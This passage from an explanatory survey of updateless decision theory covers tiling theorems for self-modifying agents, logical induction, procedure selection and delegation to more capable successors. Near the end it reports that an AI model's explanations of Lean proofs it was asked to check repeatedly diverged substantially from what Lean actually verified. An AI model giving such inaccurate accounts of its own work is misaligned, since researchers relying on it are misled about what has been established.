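| 4 | max over *b* of (max over *a* of V(*a*, *b*)) | 10 | At least as large, because *f* is one of the responses compared |
| 5 | max over *a* of V(*a*, *J*) | 10 | At least as large, by Faith in Joint Argmax |
| 6 | max over *a* of V(*a*, *L*) | 10 | Equal, by Action Coordination |
| 7 | max over *a* of V(*a*) | 10 | Equal, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

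In line 2, instead of the soldering, we pretend that the robot takes the tunnel of its own accord. In line 3, it may change what it packs, so it packs the lamp, which is better for a tunnel. In line 4, it may also change its later choice, so it packs the map and takes the road. These steps use only the fact that having more options cannot lower a maximum.

A UDT 1.1 agent could stop at line 4 and adopt the best pair. A UDT 1.0 agent controls only its present response, so the proof must still connect the best pair with what the agent will actually do. Line 5 replaces the named later action, the road, with the description *J*. Line 6 replaces *J* with *L*, which the agent is certain is the same action. Line 7 drops the supposition about the later choice, because supposing something the agent is already certain of doesn't change any expected utility.

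Line 7 is the expected utility of the best present action that leaves the robot unmodified. It is at least as large as line 1, and the same argument applies to every other modification of this kind. UDT 1.0 therefore does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, though ties are possible, as with UDT 1.1.

The robot never needs to know that it will take the road. Demski and colleagues count the result as Vingean because the agent knows only that its later actions will be consistent with the definition of UDT 1.0. The theorem seems to require some ignorance. If the robot had already worked out that it would take the road, the tunnel would have probability zero, and V(*a*, tunnel) would be undefined. The assumptions therefore make sense only for an agent with computational uncertainty about its own later calculation.

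### How much faith is needed

Suppose the robot has the estimates in the table but has never examined how it arrives at them, so it is only 80 per cent sure that it will choose the road when it calculates at the fork. If it packs the map and leaves the choice free, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. If it packs the lamp instead, its expected value is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.8. Packing the map and soldering itself to take the road is worth 10, so it gains 0.8 by forcing the choice.

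This robot violates Faith in Joint Argmax, because line 5 falls from 10 to 9.2, but it can satisfy the other four assumptions. It may be certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 and that *L* and *J* are the same action, yet doubt which action that is. The agent that pressed green with *q* at 0.9 may have had the same problem. It would have lost the dollar if it was unsure what its calculation would pick, which violates Faith in Joint Argmax, or if it thought it might not act on the calculation, which violates Knowledge of Decision Procedure.

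Uncertainty about a later choice can also be a reason to leave the choice free. Suppose the fork leads to two tunnels, one open and one blocked. Taking the open tunnel is worth 10, and taking the blocked one is worth 0. The robot already has survey data that show which is open but has not had time to analyze them. For now it considers the tunnels equally likely to be open, so forcing either choice is worth 5. If it expects its later calculation to find the open tunnel nine times in ten, leaving the choice free is worth 9. The assumption Faith in Joint Argmax requires only that leaving the choice free be worth at least 5, so it holds here.

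More generally, if the robot's best guess now has probability *s* of being right and its later calculation has probability *c*, forcing the choice is worth 10*s* and leaving it free is worth 10*c*. The robot has no reason to bind itself as long as *c* is at least *s*. People leave decisions to their later selves for a similar reason. For example, a chess player with a promising move may take another minute before playing it.

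The assumption is demanding when the agent already has a good answer. The robot with estimates of 10 and 6 must expect a value of at least 10 from its later choice. It has to estimate the value of whatever option the argmax will pick, and that estimate must be at least as high as the one it would reach by naming the best option. Knowing that an argmax picks the option with the highest value, which is true by definition, is not enough.

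Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent need not foresee its later action, but its estimate of that action's value must be at least as high as if it had foreseen the action. Giving the agent exact knowledge of all its own estimates would satisfy the assumption, but the agent could then work out its action by comparing them and would no longer be trusting a choice it couldn't foresee.

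The assumption also allows the agent to overestimate its later choice. In the two-tunnel case, suppose the robot expects its later calculation to be right nine times in ten, but it is right only four times in ten. The robot leaves the choice free and gets 4 on average, when forcing either choice would have given it 5, yet it still satisfies the assumption. The theorem concerns whether the agent wants to change itself, and an overconfident agent may be wrong not to want to.

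Another weakness is that several of the assumptions place one expectation inside another. To reason about *L* or *J*, the agent needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities, and there a probabilistic agent can run into some of the Löbian difficulties again. Paul Christiano and three co-authors proposed a framework for such self-reference in 2013. Demski and colleagues think restating the theorem in this framework would be an improvement, although no computer could run the framework either.

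### Changing more than one response

Demski and colleagues describe their restrictions on self-modification as "obviously severe". They expect that Limited Self-Modification can be weakened significantly, but probably only by strengthening another assumption. In a three-turn version of the button game, three green presses pay $10, three red presses pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. An agent that is almost certain to press red on the other two turns gains nothing by pressing green and forcing one of the others to be green, because the remaining press will almost certainly be red. If it can force both to be green, it raises its winnings from about $5 to $10. Action Coordination does not exclude this case, because it compares only two responses at a time, and red and red looks best for each pair.

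Demski and colleagues also expect even the most realistic theorems to have some limits, particularly theorems about agents that learn. An agent can learn whether a temporary change was good by observing its effects. But a permanent change affects infinitely many later choices, so the agent will never have seen all the consequences.

Like the theorem for UDT 1.1, the restriction also leaves out modifications that improve an agent's thinking. The present and later choices use the same prior, so the later self may have carried the calculation further, but it cannot have better probabilities to work with. The theorem therefore gives the agent a reason to leave a later choice to an unmodified version of itself, but does not settle whether to replace that version with a more capable one.

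### Copying a rival's moves

An earlier attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, posted in 2018 by a researcher under the name Diffractor, did allow the later self to have different probabilities. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the program that will choose next. Utility depends on the whole sequence of actions. The aim is to show that an agent that starts as an expected utility maximiser will hand over to another maximiser at every step. The argument requires a fair environment and three further assumptions.

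One of the assumptions resembles Faith in Joint Argmax. If the agent is going to take action 4, it must value "I take an action" exactly as highly as action 4. A CDT agent can violate this assumption when it plays matching pennies against a powerful predictor. It always loses, but sees each time that the other side of the coin would have won, so it learns to randomise and comes to value heads and tails at 0.5 each. It also knows that it loses whatever it does, so it values "I pick a side" at zero. An EDT agent satisfies the assumption because it values heads, tails and "I pick a side" all at zero.

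Another assumption is that the maximiser can copy rival programs. Suppose a fair environment rewards the correct steps of a dance with a utility of 10, and the maximiser assigns a probability of only 70 per cent to the next step being left. Moving left then has an expected utility of 7, while handing over to a program that always gets the steps right has an expected utility of 10, even though the reward doesn't depend on which program dances. The maximiser can avoid handing over if it can compute the other program's next move and make that move itself. Its present version doesn't need to compute the move, as long as the version that has to act can do so in time.

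This is a good reason for an agent not to hand control to any program it can run itself. It doesn't apply to a program that needs more computation than the agent has, and the post accepts that an agent that cannot find out what a rival would do may have a reason to become that rival, even in a fair environment. For example, a person playing chess could not work out Deep Blue's moves by hand and would do better to let it play. The successors covered by the Vingean principle are often programs that the agent cannot run.

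The last assumption is that the agent trusts its later estimates, even after supposing that it takes a particular action now. Its present estimate must equal the average of the estimates it expects to have later. Diffractor called this "emphatically false in general", but thought it extremely plausible when the later self has become certain whether the supposition is true. Some of the argument relies on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they compute longer. One reader objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true statements. Diffractor replied that the argument needs only statements settled by the next step, but later in the same discussion reported being less confident in the assumption.

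Diffractor also named weaknesses in the argument, which needs exact equalities that logical inductors reach only in the limit. The argument also fails if the agent ever explores, that is, occasionally takes an action it considers worse. But an agent that never explores may have nonsensical estimates for the actions it never takes, and the proof depends on those estimates. The agent is also an updateful EDT agent, and the post does not extend the result to cases where a later action affects the probability of an earlier observation. Theorems about UDT are meant to cover such cases, so neither result includes the other.

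### Unreliable modifications and messages between turns

The theorems on UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 treat self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain. In Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), written for the second ILIAD conference, the agent instead assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

The change is realistic because it is often unclear whether an action counts as self-modification. A robot that enters a hot tunnel may damage its processor without meaning to modify itself. Reliability can also decide whether an intended modification is worthwhile. The robot that expected 9.2 from a free choice and 10 from a forced one might have a soldering iron that works nine times in ten. If a failed attempt leaves its later choice free, soldering is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9.2 = 9.92, so it should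 still solder. If a failed attempt destroys the robot, leaving it with nothing, soldering is worth only 9, so it should not solder.

According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the project began when his colleague Scott Garrabrant suggested improving the earlier theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. Demski's first informal proof sketch was wrong, and he discarded several drafts of the formal version.

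The two-button case suggests why communication might help. Suppose the agent's memory is still erased after the first turn, but a reliable light shows which button it pressed. The agent's observation on the second turn now depends on its first choice. When the light is green, pressing green earns $10 and pressing red earns nothing. The response to a green light makes no difference in worlds where the light is red, so UDT 1.0 presses green in response to a green light as long as its prior gives that light a nonzero probability. For the same reason, it presses red when the light is red. If the agent knows this on the first turn, it can expect $10 from pressing green and $5 from pressing red, so it presses green and gains nothing by soldering.

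*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed web note from 2026, tries to weaken the assumption that Demski and colleagues found too strong. It claims that if line 5 of the proof falls short of line 4 by at most ε, a self-modifying action can be better than the best alternative by at most ε. One can check this from the table above, since the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once and no later line enlarges the shortfall. The robot that expected 9.2 had a shortfall of 0.8 and stood to gain exactly 0.8 by soldering.

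The note also claims that the average shortfall tends to zero for an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and learns from the results, under further conditions on how it learns. Even if this is correct, the agent could still make large errors. It could fall short by 0.8 on its 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th choices, and so on, and its average shortfall after 1,000 choices would be only 0.0032. A low average matters little if one of those choices is whether to modify itself permanently. The agent may also face the decision to build a much more capable successor only once, with no earlier results of the same kind to learn from.

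Demski has since given less priority to perfecting updateless decision theory. In *Abram Demski*, his profile on the website of the research mentoring programme MATS, he describes modelling trust between updateful reasoners instead. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents AI progress, and he wants to know when one should trust the other.

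## Choosing a procedure in advance and delegating to it

Procedure selection means choosing a program in advance to work out an agent's later responses, instead of choosing a finished table of responses. An agent can do this even when it cannot yet work out all the responses itself. For example, a chess player might decide to search for as long as the clock allows and then play the best move found. This rule fits on one line, but no computer could store a full table of the moves it would produce.

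The early agent can choose a program without predicting its moves, but it has to compare programs whose results it has not computed, so it needs probabilities for those results.

### Betting on mathematics

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) constructed an algorithm that assigns such probabilities to every statement in a formal mathematical language and revises them as it computes. A shorter account by the same researchers, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), explains the probabilities as prices on a stock market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the algorithm gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent on a certain day, traders can buy the share from the algorithm or sell it one for 50 cents that day.

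The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of their input. Roughly, the algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited amount.

As far as anyone can tell, about one digit of pi in ten is a 7. If an inductor kept pricing shares in "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for digits too far along to calculate in time, a trader could sell one share for every such digit and pay out $1 on a tenth of them, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. No trader can keep profiting like this from an inductor forever, so its prices must settle near 10 cents, a sensible probability for digits it has not computed.

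Similar reasoning applies to the inductor's beliefs about its own future beliefs. If it priced a recognisable class of shares at 50 cents each day and usually raised them to 60 cents the next, a trader could repeatedly buy them and resell them at a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones.

These results are about the long run. A trader that makes a large profit in the first thousand days and nothing afterwards has still made only a limited profit, so an inductor's early prices can be very bad.

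### How the early stage selects a program

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, used a logical inductor to make updateless choices with computational uncertainty. He called the method policy selection, but what the agent selects is a program. For its *n*th decision, the agent has time to run its inductor for *n* steps. It does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, *f*(*n*).
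2. It takes a list of candidate procedures, each a program that receives the inductor's later beliefs and returns an action.
3. It uses its early beliefs to estimate its expected utility on the supposition that it selects each candidate.
4. It selects the candidate with the highest estimate.
5. It runs the inductor for the rest of the *n* steps, gives the resulting beliefs to the selected procedure, and takes the action that the procedure returns.

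If E₀ is expected utility according to the early beliefs, *R* is the list of candidates and *B* is the set of later beliefs, then

ρ\* = argmax over ρ in *R* of E₀(*u* | ρ\* = ρ)

action = ρ\*(*B*)

The first line has the same form as UDT 1.1, but uses programs instead of tables and the inductor's early beliefs instead of the prior. One candidate program is always "take whichever action looks best according to the later beliefs", so the agent can select ordinary updateful reasoning, and does so whenever the early beliefs favour it.

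Demski suggests letting *f*(*n*) be the logarithm of *n*. With logarithms to base 2, rounded down, an agent that can run its inductor for 1,048,576 steps would select its procedure after 20. The early stage may not have a price for statements that mention a number as large as *n*, so it estimates how each candidate would do on an unspecified problem with a 20-step early stage. That description fits every *n* from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. The selected procedure can still respond to the particular problem, because the agent knows which problem it faces by the time it acts.

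Comparing many candidates can also make the agent overestimate the one that looks best. Suppose 1,000 procedures are each worth $50, but the agent's estimates are off by up to $10 either way. The procedure with the highest estimate will probably look worth nearly $60. A trader could profit by betting that the top candidates are worth less than estimated, and these bets would bring the estimates down. But the trader needs time to find those candidates, so Demski lets the list of candidates grow only slowly as *n* increases. He thought some growth rate would probably work but did not calculate one.

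The agent also occasionally selects a procedure at random, because otherwise a bad early belief could survive indefinitely. For example, an agent offered $5 or $10 might start out believing that taking the $10 leads to disaster, always take the $5, and never find out that it was wrong.

### Two boxes and a mathematics question

Suppose an agent has two tasks tomorrow. One is Newcomb's problem, with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000. The predictor has the agent's code and one hour of computing time, and we can assume her forecast will be right. The other task is to say whether a certain 100-digit number has an even or odd number of prime factors, and the right answer earns $100. The agent has a day to compute before it acts, which is enough time to find the answer. After only one minute of computing, it would have to guess.

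An agent that fixes a table of actions after the first minute might choose "take one box, and answer 'even'". The predictor reads the table and puts the million in that box. The answer is right half the time, so it adds an expected $50.

Now suppose the agent fixes nothing in advance and reasons freely for the whole day. It answers the question correctly, but it also has time to repeat the predictor's hour of calculation and learn what she put in the opaque box. It then treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor cannot repeat a day of calculation in an hour, but she can see that the agent will work out her prediction and take both boxes whatever it finds, so she leaves the opaque box empty.

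Researchers call this problem "agent simulates predictor". The agent loses $999,000 because it can calculate more than the predictor can, and a slower machine running the same code might have earned the million. Evidential reasoning does not help, for the same reason as in transparent Newcomb.

With procedure selection, the agent spends the first minute comparing programs. It does not yet know what the predictor will do, and it expects her forecast to match whichever program it selects. It selects "take one box, and answer the question using the later beliefs". The predictor repeats this selection and sees that the instruction to take one box does not depend on anything the agent computes later, so she puts in the million.

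| Way of choosing | Boxes | Question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | $1,000,000 | $50 | $1,000,050 |
| Unrestricted later reasoning | $1,000 | $100 | $1,100 |
| Selected procedure | $1,000,000 | $100 | $1,000,100 |

The procedure does only slightly better than the table because there is only one question. With a thousand questions of the same kind, the table would do $50,000 worse than the procedure.

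In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a weaker logical inductor and may be unsure what the agent will do. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent, the agent can exploit this by taking one box with, say, 96 per cent probability, which is worth $1,000,040 on average. If the predictor instead puts in a sum proportional to that probability, each percentage point of one-boxing adds $10,000 to the box and costs the agent $10, so the best procedure always takes one box.

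An agent whose code leads it to take one box can earn the million on the first round. The predictor does not need to watch any earlier rounds if she has the agent's source code and time to reason about it, since she can learn from similar calculations. The agent can therefore have a reason to take one box even if it cares only about today and not about its reputation in later rounds.

In the early stage, the agent judges a procedure by what would probably follow from selecting it, much as an EDT agent judges an action, but it need not repeat that agent's mistakes. In XOR blackmail, a predictor knows whether a rare disaster has struck the agent. She sends a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these is true: the disaster has struck, or the agent would pay on reading the letter. Suppose the disaster costs $1,000,000 and has a probability of 1 per cent. An EDT agent holding the letter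 reasons that if it pays, there has been no disaster, so it pays. An agent selecting a procedure before any letter arrives sees that the disaster is equally likely whichever procedure it selects. A procedure that pays would receive the letter in the 99 per cent of cases with no disaster, at an average cost of $990, so the agent selects one that refuses.

### When to choose

The agent in the two-task example selects its procedure after a minute. If it waited two hours, it could work out the predictor's forecast first, and every procedure that takes both boxes would look $1,000 better. After only a millisecond, it might not have learned that predictors tend to be right, and its estimates would be close to arbitrary. A good time to select, if one exists, is somewhere between these two.

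Demski illustrates the effect of this choice with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega consults a mathematical fact instead of tossing a coin. Omega might ask for $10 if some distant digit of pi is even, and pay $100 if it is odd and the agent would have paid if it had been even. If the early stage can't calculate the digit, the policy of paying is worth about $45 and the agent pays. A slower-growing *f* makes the agent pay in cases with easier calculations, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies. To pay when Omega's "coin" is whether 7 × 8 is even, the agent would have to select its procedure using beliefs too primitive to settle that question, and such beliefs would probably fail to rule out many other absurdities.

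Sometimes the agent knows the relevant fact from the start. Demski imagines a creator who wants an agent that plants flowers. She runs the agent's code only if she can foresee that it will plant them. The agent dislikes planting flowers but prefers it to never existing. If the early stage does not know whether the creator ran the code, it selects a procedure that plants. But a designer might reasonably start the agent's reasoning with facts about itself or data from its sensors, and the agent could infer from these that it exists. The early stage would then have no reason to choose planting, however early it made its selection.

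Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could instead look for such problems at the start and decide to ignore the result of Omega's coin. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise the problems. He also doubted that facts divide neatly into those an agent should use and those it should ignore. A procedure can use a fact for one purpose and not for another. In the two-task example, it might use what it has learned about large numbers to answer the question, even if the predictor had used the same result to fill her boxes.

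An agent could choose how long to think before it selects a procedure. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski describes UDT 2, a proposed version of the theory that selects programs in this way. An agent that selects a procedure at a fixed early stage can do much the same, because one of its candidates is "compute for another hour, then select again". Choosing early then seems to have no disadvantage, since the agent can always choose to wait.

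But the agent has to know at the early stage when waiting is safe. It can sensibly wait on the mathematics question, but waiting would be ruinous for the boxes because the agent will know the prediction after another hour or two. Demski argues that the agent's early beliefs must at least reflect how poor they are, or it will settle on a bad procedure when it should have waited. Logical induction gives essentially no guarantee that beliefs will meet this condition over short times.

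Richard Ngo proposed, in a comment on Demski's 2017 post, that an even earlier stage could decide how the early stage should choose. Martín Soto replied that he and Demski had tried adding such stages. Each added stage gives some protection against learning too much before deciding, but also lets a more ignorant stage make silly decisions. Soto concluded that no general rule can find the right moment to decide, because an agent would need to know in advance which information it wanted to learn. Some rules might still work well on the problems we expect agents to face.

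Other agents make the timing harder. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver visibly commits to driving straight, an updateful opponent will swerve, so an updateless driver gains by deciding first. If both drivers are updateless, both want to decide first. According to Demski's 2019 essay, this becomes "a race to make the most uninformed decision", in which each driver chooses a complicated plan in very little time. They crash if each commits to driving straight before working out what the other will do.

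A procedure chosen in advance can respond to what the agent later learns about the other player. For a prisoner's dilemma, Demski suggested a procedure that cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it later assigns to the other player cooperating. Two agents using it would push each other towards cooperation. But each could then gain by cooperating slightly less often than the other, so he regarded cooperation only as a plausible outcome. By 2019 he thought that agents can coordinate reliably only by learning about each other, which means updating on the results of their calculations. He still thought it wise to be updateless about ordinary facts, such as how a coin lands. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto likewise lists poorer coordination among the reasons updateless agents may do worse on average in complex environments.

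### Delegating to a more capable program

Choosing a procedure in advance avoids the Vingean objection in its original form, because the agent no longer has to compute every later choice. In the two-task example, the early stage selects a program without knowing whether it will answer "even" or "odd". But it needs a reason to expect that the answer will probably be right. As with the robot's two tunnels, it should delegate only if the program is more likely to be right than its own guess.

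Scott Garrabrant, in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), argues that delegation is the main difficulty in extending UDT to agents with computational uncertainty. An agent that already knows all of mathematics can choose a table at the start and follow it afterwards. If the agent is still learning mathematics, it will know more later than it does at the start, so some of the reasoning must be left until later. The early agent must therefore hand control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand. People face the same problem when they build a machine more capable than themselves and want it to keep serving their purposes. Garrabrant calls this problem robust delegation. He adds that the part of the agent that stays in control must be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and that a much more powerful later agent must go on following it.

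The early agent therefore has to judge whether the program that makes the later choices is reliable, rather than whether each choice will be good. This can be far easier. Most people can't check a calculator's long divisions in their heads, but they can test it on sums they know and learn something about how it works.

The procedures that do well in Demski's examples also tend to be short. They compare a few expected utilities or look up a probability, and leave most of the reasoning to the inductor. The early agent can read a short program, and it has a theorem that supports trusting the inductor's later beliefs, at least in the long run. But that trust is not enough reason to delegate the decision. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the later agent is right about what is in the box and right that the second box adds $1,000, but its choice still costs it $999,000.

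The agent may therefore want to trust its later reasoning about the question but not about the boxes. *Local Trust* discusses this kind of limited deference among people, who may listen to a doctor about their treatment but not their careers. In the two-task example, the limit has to hold very reliably. A sound procedure earns $50 more than the fixed table, but if the procedure had a flaw that led it to take both boxes, and the predictor noticed, the agent would lose $999,000. The early agent should prefer the table unless it thinks the chance of such a flaw is below about 1 in 20,000. The agent might reach that confidence about a two-line program, but probably not about a program that rewrites large parts of itself during the day.

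Demski also considered whether a procedure selected for a whole series of decisions would later replace itself. He thought one could probably rule this out when the replacement would run about as fast, because the existing procedure could consult the inductor's beliefs about what the replacement would do, and then do that. He did not prove this, and he set aside changes made only for speed and environments that reward self-rewriting. Even if he is right, the agent remains committed to a procedure it chose when it knew very little. If it later finds a better way of selecting procedures, it can use it only if the original procedure allows for that. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which procedure to use without conflicting with its earlier choice.

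A longer early stage does not always improve the selection. In a problem called Troll Bridge, staying put is worth 5 and crossing a bridge is worth 10, but if the agent crosses only because of one of its random selections, a troll destroys the bridge and crossing is worth 0. An agent that crosses because it has decided to is safe. But suppose the early stage has a proof that crossing is worth 0. It will then select a procedure that stays put, so if the agent crosses anyway, it must be acting at random, and the troll will destroy the bridge. This shows that if there is a proof that crossing is worth 0, then crossing is worth 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing is worth 0, and it will refuse to cross.

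A slower-growing *f* only delays the discovery of this proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested working out what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial money wanted to cross. Demski thought the proof would ruin the trader, at least in inductors whose prices jump to certainty as soon as they find a proof, but he agreed that someone should check. If the argument is sound, the early agent can reject a good procedure because of something it has correctly proved about itself.

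The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that rewriting now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search for proofs. One part of the machine works on its task while another searches for proofs about the whole machine, including the searcher. A proof gives stronger assurance than an inductor's estimate, provided that the machine's axioms correctly describe it and its surroundings. But the machine may be unable to find proofs for many useful changes, and the Löbian obstacle applies if a rewrite's benefits depend on proofs that the new version has yet to find. The machine is also updateful, because it counts only expected rewards from its present state onwards, so it would not pay Omega after learning that it had lost the toss.

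### Theorems about logical inductors

Some earlier work at MIRI let agents reason about their own later choices by giving them a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can report the output of any computation, including computations that consult the device itself. An agent with such an oracle could trust its successor by looking up what the successor will do. This violates the Vingean principle, and no computer we know how to build could work this way. Logical inductors are slow, but a computer can run them, so a theorem about trust between them would be more informative.

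Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, proved a restricted theorem of this kind. His agent takes an endless series of actions, each either 0 or 1, and a known function turns the whole series into a utility. At each step the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of each action, assuming that it will also make the later choices, and takes the action with the higher estimate. The agent compares choosing for itself with letting a rival program choose for a while. By the theorem, for any fixed number of steps, the agent eventually expects to gain nothing by handing those steps to the rival. Because later actions affect total utility less and less, Eisenstat rescales the utility at each step to keep the comparison from becoming trivial.

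The proof starts with the one-step case. The agent values "whatever I do next" about as highly as the particular action it will take. It takes the action with the higher estimate, so it values that action at least as highly as the rival's. It can also compute the rival's action, so it values "whatever the rival does next" about as highly as that particular action. For two steps, the agent imagines itself one step later and repeats the argument, relying on the inductor's trust in its own later estimates.

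The opening claim about "whatever I do next" is an assumption that resembles Faith in Joint Argmax. This assumption must also hold after the rival has been choosing for several steps, when the agent has a recent history it would not have produced. A horizon of ten steps has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such histories. The agent has little experience of histories it never chooses, so its estimates for them may stay wrong.

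This also explains why the horizon is fixed. With 1,024 histories, the agent can wait until its estimates are good enough for all of them. If the horizon grew over time, new histories might appear faster than the agent could learn about them, and its estimates would never all be good enough at once. Small doubts also accumulate over many steps. A swimmer who is 99 per cent sure of continuing after each stroke has about a 90 per cent chance of completing ten strokes, but less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 500. The swimmer might therefore stay ashore, even if continuing to swim would certainly lead to the island.

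Two other restrictions matter more for delegation. The agent must be able to compute the rival's actions efficiently, and the rival's choices must not depend on prices the agent's inductor will set later. Like Diffractor's argument, the theorem therefore does not cover rivals too powerful for the agent to simulate.

The other restriction concerns counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Since utility is a known function of the actions, the agent can substitute a different action and recalculate. One advantage is that the agent learns to cross Troll Bridge. But the substitution leaves everyone's predictions of the action unchanged, as it does for a CDT agent. The agent therefore takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it would end up with $1,100 in the two-task example. The theorem gives an agent some reason to trust its own later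 reasoning, but only where nobody's prediction of that reasoning affects the outcome.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the unreviewed web note, tries to extend the UDT 1.0 theorem to logical inductors. Its main version requires the agent's present and later choices to be statistically independent. To see why, suppose one action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does later, and another is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better by 0.1 whatever the agent does later, but if choosing it is a sign that the agent will make the worse later choice, and choosing the second is a sign that it will make the better one, then the first is worth 0.2 and the second 0.8. Independence excludes such cases, but links between choices are often the reason for using UDT. The note offers an alternative condition, that the agent's present action be the best one to combine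 with every possible later response. The two-button case fails this condition because green is best combined with green, and red with red.

In 2026, Demski and Anson Berns began working on trust between two logical inductors, setting updatelessness aside. They started from the philosophy paper "Deference Done Better", which connects trusting an expert with being willing to let the expert's probabilities guide one's decisions. In the two-task example, an early agent that trusted a later inductor in this sense would let the inductor's probabilities settle the mathematics question. Demski has concentrated on finding designs that meet such a criterion, while Berns has concentrated on showing which proposed designs fail to meet it.

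Nobody has yet established how much of this work is correct. The two researchers produced most of it in conversation with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked it to check the arguments in Lean, a programming language for computer-verified proofs. When Demski released the transcripts and summaries, he had not read the Lean proofs or even the statements they proved. He had relied on the model's explanations, and several times had found large gaps between those explanations and what Lean had verified. He was working through the results himself to write them up, and warned readers to treat the released material with caution. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a realistic case of trust.

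In his MATS profile, Demski says he accepts simplifications at first and hopes to move towards more realistic models. One simplification is that the work deals only with whether a system has been given the right aims, not with whether training would make it pursue them. It also ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a prediction helps bring about what it predicts. The agents in the model take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so even if all the results are correct, an early agent could not use them to decide when to trust a program whose choices somebody else is predicting.

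## When the early choice rests on poor beliefs

An agent that fixes a table of responses in advance or delegates to a program has to choose using the beliefs it has at the time, and it will later find that some of them were wrong. A UDT agent keeps to its early choice anyway. In counterfactual mugging the agent pays only once, but Demski has described a case in which it keeps paying forever.

### Paying Omega every week

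Omega tosses a fair coin once. If it lands tails, Omega visits the agent every week, forever, and asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega works out in which weeks the agent would have paid after tails, and gives the agent $10,000 for each of them. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed tails.

Under the prior, paying in any given week is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. This is still true in the hundredth week, when the agent's total payments reach $10,000. If the agent values each week's money at 99.9 per cent of the previous week's, paying forever is worth $4.95 million, more than any policy of stopping early.

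Demski suspected that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week. But one of his readers was content to pay for fifty years, because the possible winnings were a hundred times the cost. Another saw no difference between the repeated visits and a single visit at which Omega asks for a recurring payment. That seems right, so the repetition gives no new reason to refuse, though it may show that some people agree to pay once only because the sum is small.

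Demski then replaced the coin with a digit in the binary expansion of π, the same digit every week. An agent whose prior dates from before it calculated the digit gives each value a probability of one half, so under UDT it again pays forever. But the agent can calculate the digit, and it will then know that the outcome in which it gets rich is mathematically impossible. One reader would pay whenever Omega used a coin but probably never when it used π, because a different digit would conflict with other things we know. A defender of UDT can answer that the agent's prior did not include that conflict, and that the bet was good by that prior. They disagree about whether an agent should keep acting on a prior from before it did the calculation, as it would on a prior from before a coin toss.

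Demski came to prefer an example in which the prior is more clearly at fault. Suppose an agent's prior gives equal probability to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where lizards admire updateful reasoning and reward anyone who would have refused Omega on Earth. Paying Omega once is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and refusing is worth half the lizards' reward, so the agent refuses if the reward is above $4,950. It refuses even if it has lived on Earth for years without seeing a lizard. If the prior gave Lizard World a probability of only 1 per cent, a reward of $500,000 would still make the agent refuse.

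An agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world its designers have not described, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds. One reader objected that for every world that rewards refusing there may be another that punishes it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel out. Another reader pointed out that a strange prior can also mislead an updateful agent, for instance by leading it to expect that a god will reward people after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that UDT has this problem as well as the Lizard World problem. No observation on Earth rules out a reward after death, but looking out of the window provides good evidence against living in Lizard World, and an updateful agent can act on that evidence.

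In one remedy, which resembles policy selection, the agent at time *t* applies UDT with the beliefs it held at an earlier time *f*(*t*). Suppose *f*(*t*) is again the base-2 logarithm, rounded down, and Omega first visits in week 8. In week 256 the agent starts to use its beliefs from week 8, which include the result of the toss, so it stops paying after 248 payments. Demski does not claim that every rational agent must learn in this way. The remedy limits what the agent can lose on one coin, but in week 8 the agent still uses a prior under which paying forever is best, so it would bind itself to keep paying from week 256 on if it could.

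### Evidence about Omega's coin

The lizards do damage because the prior connects what the agent does on Earth with what it receives elsewhere. Without such connections, UDT uses evidence in the ordinary way, as Demski and colleagues show with another version of counterfactual mugging. Here Omega's coin may be biased, and the agent initially considers every degree of bias equally likely. Omega makes several demonstration tosses in front of the agent, then an official one. If the official toss lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega may give the agent $100, depending on whether the agent would have paid after heads.

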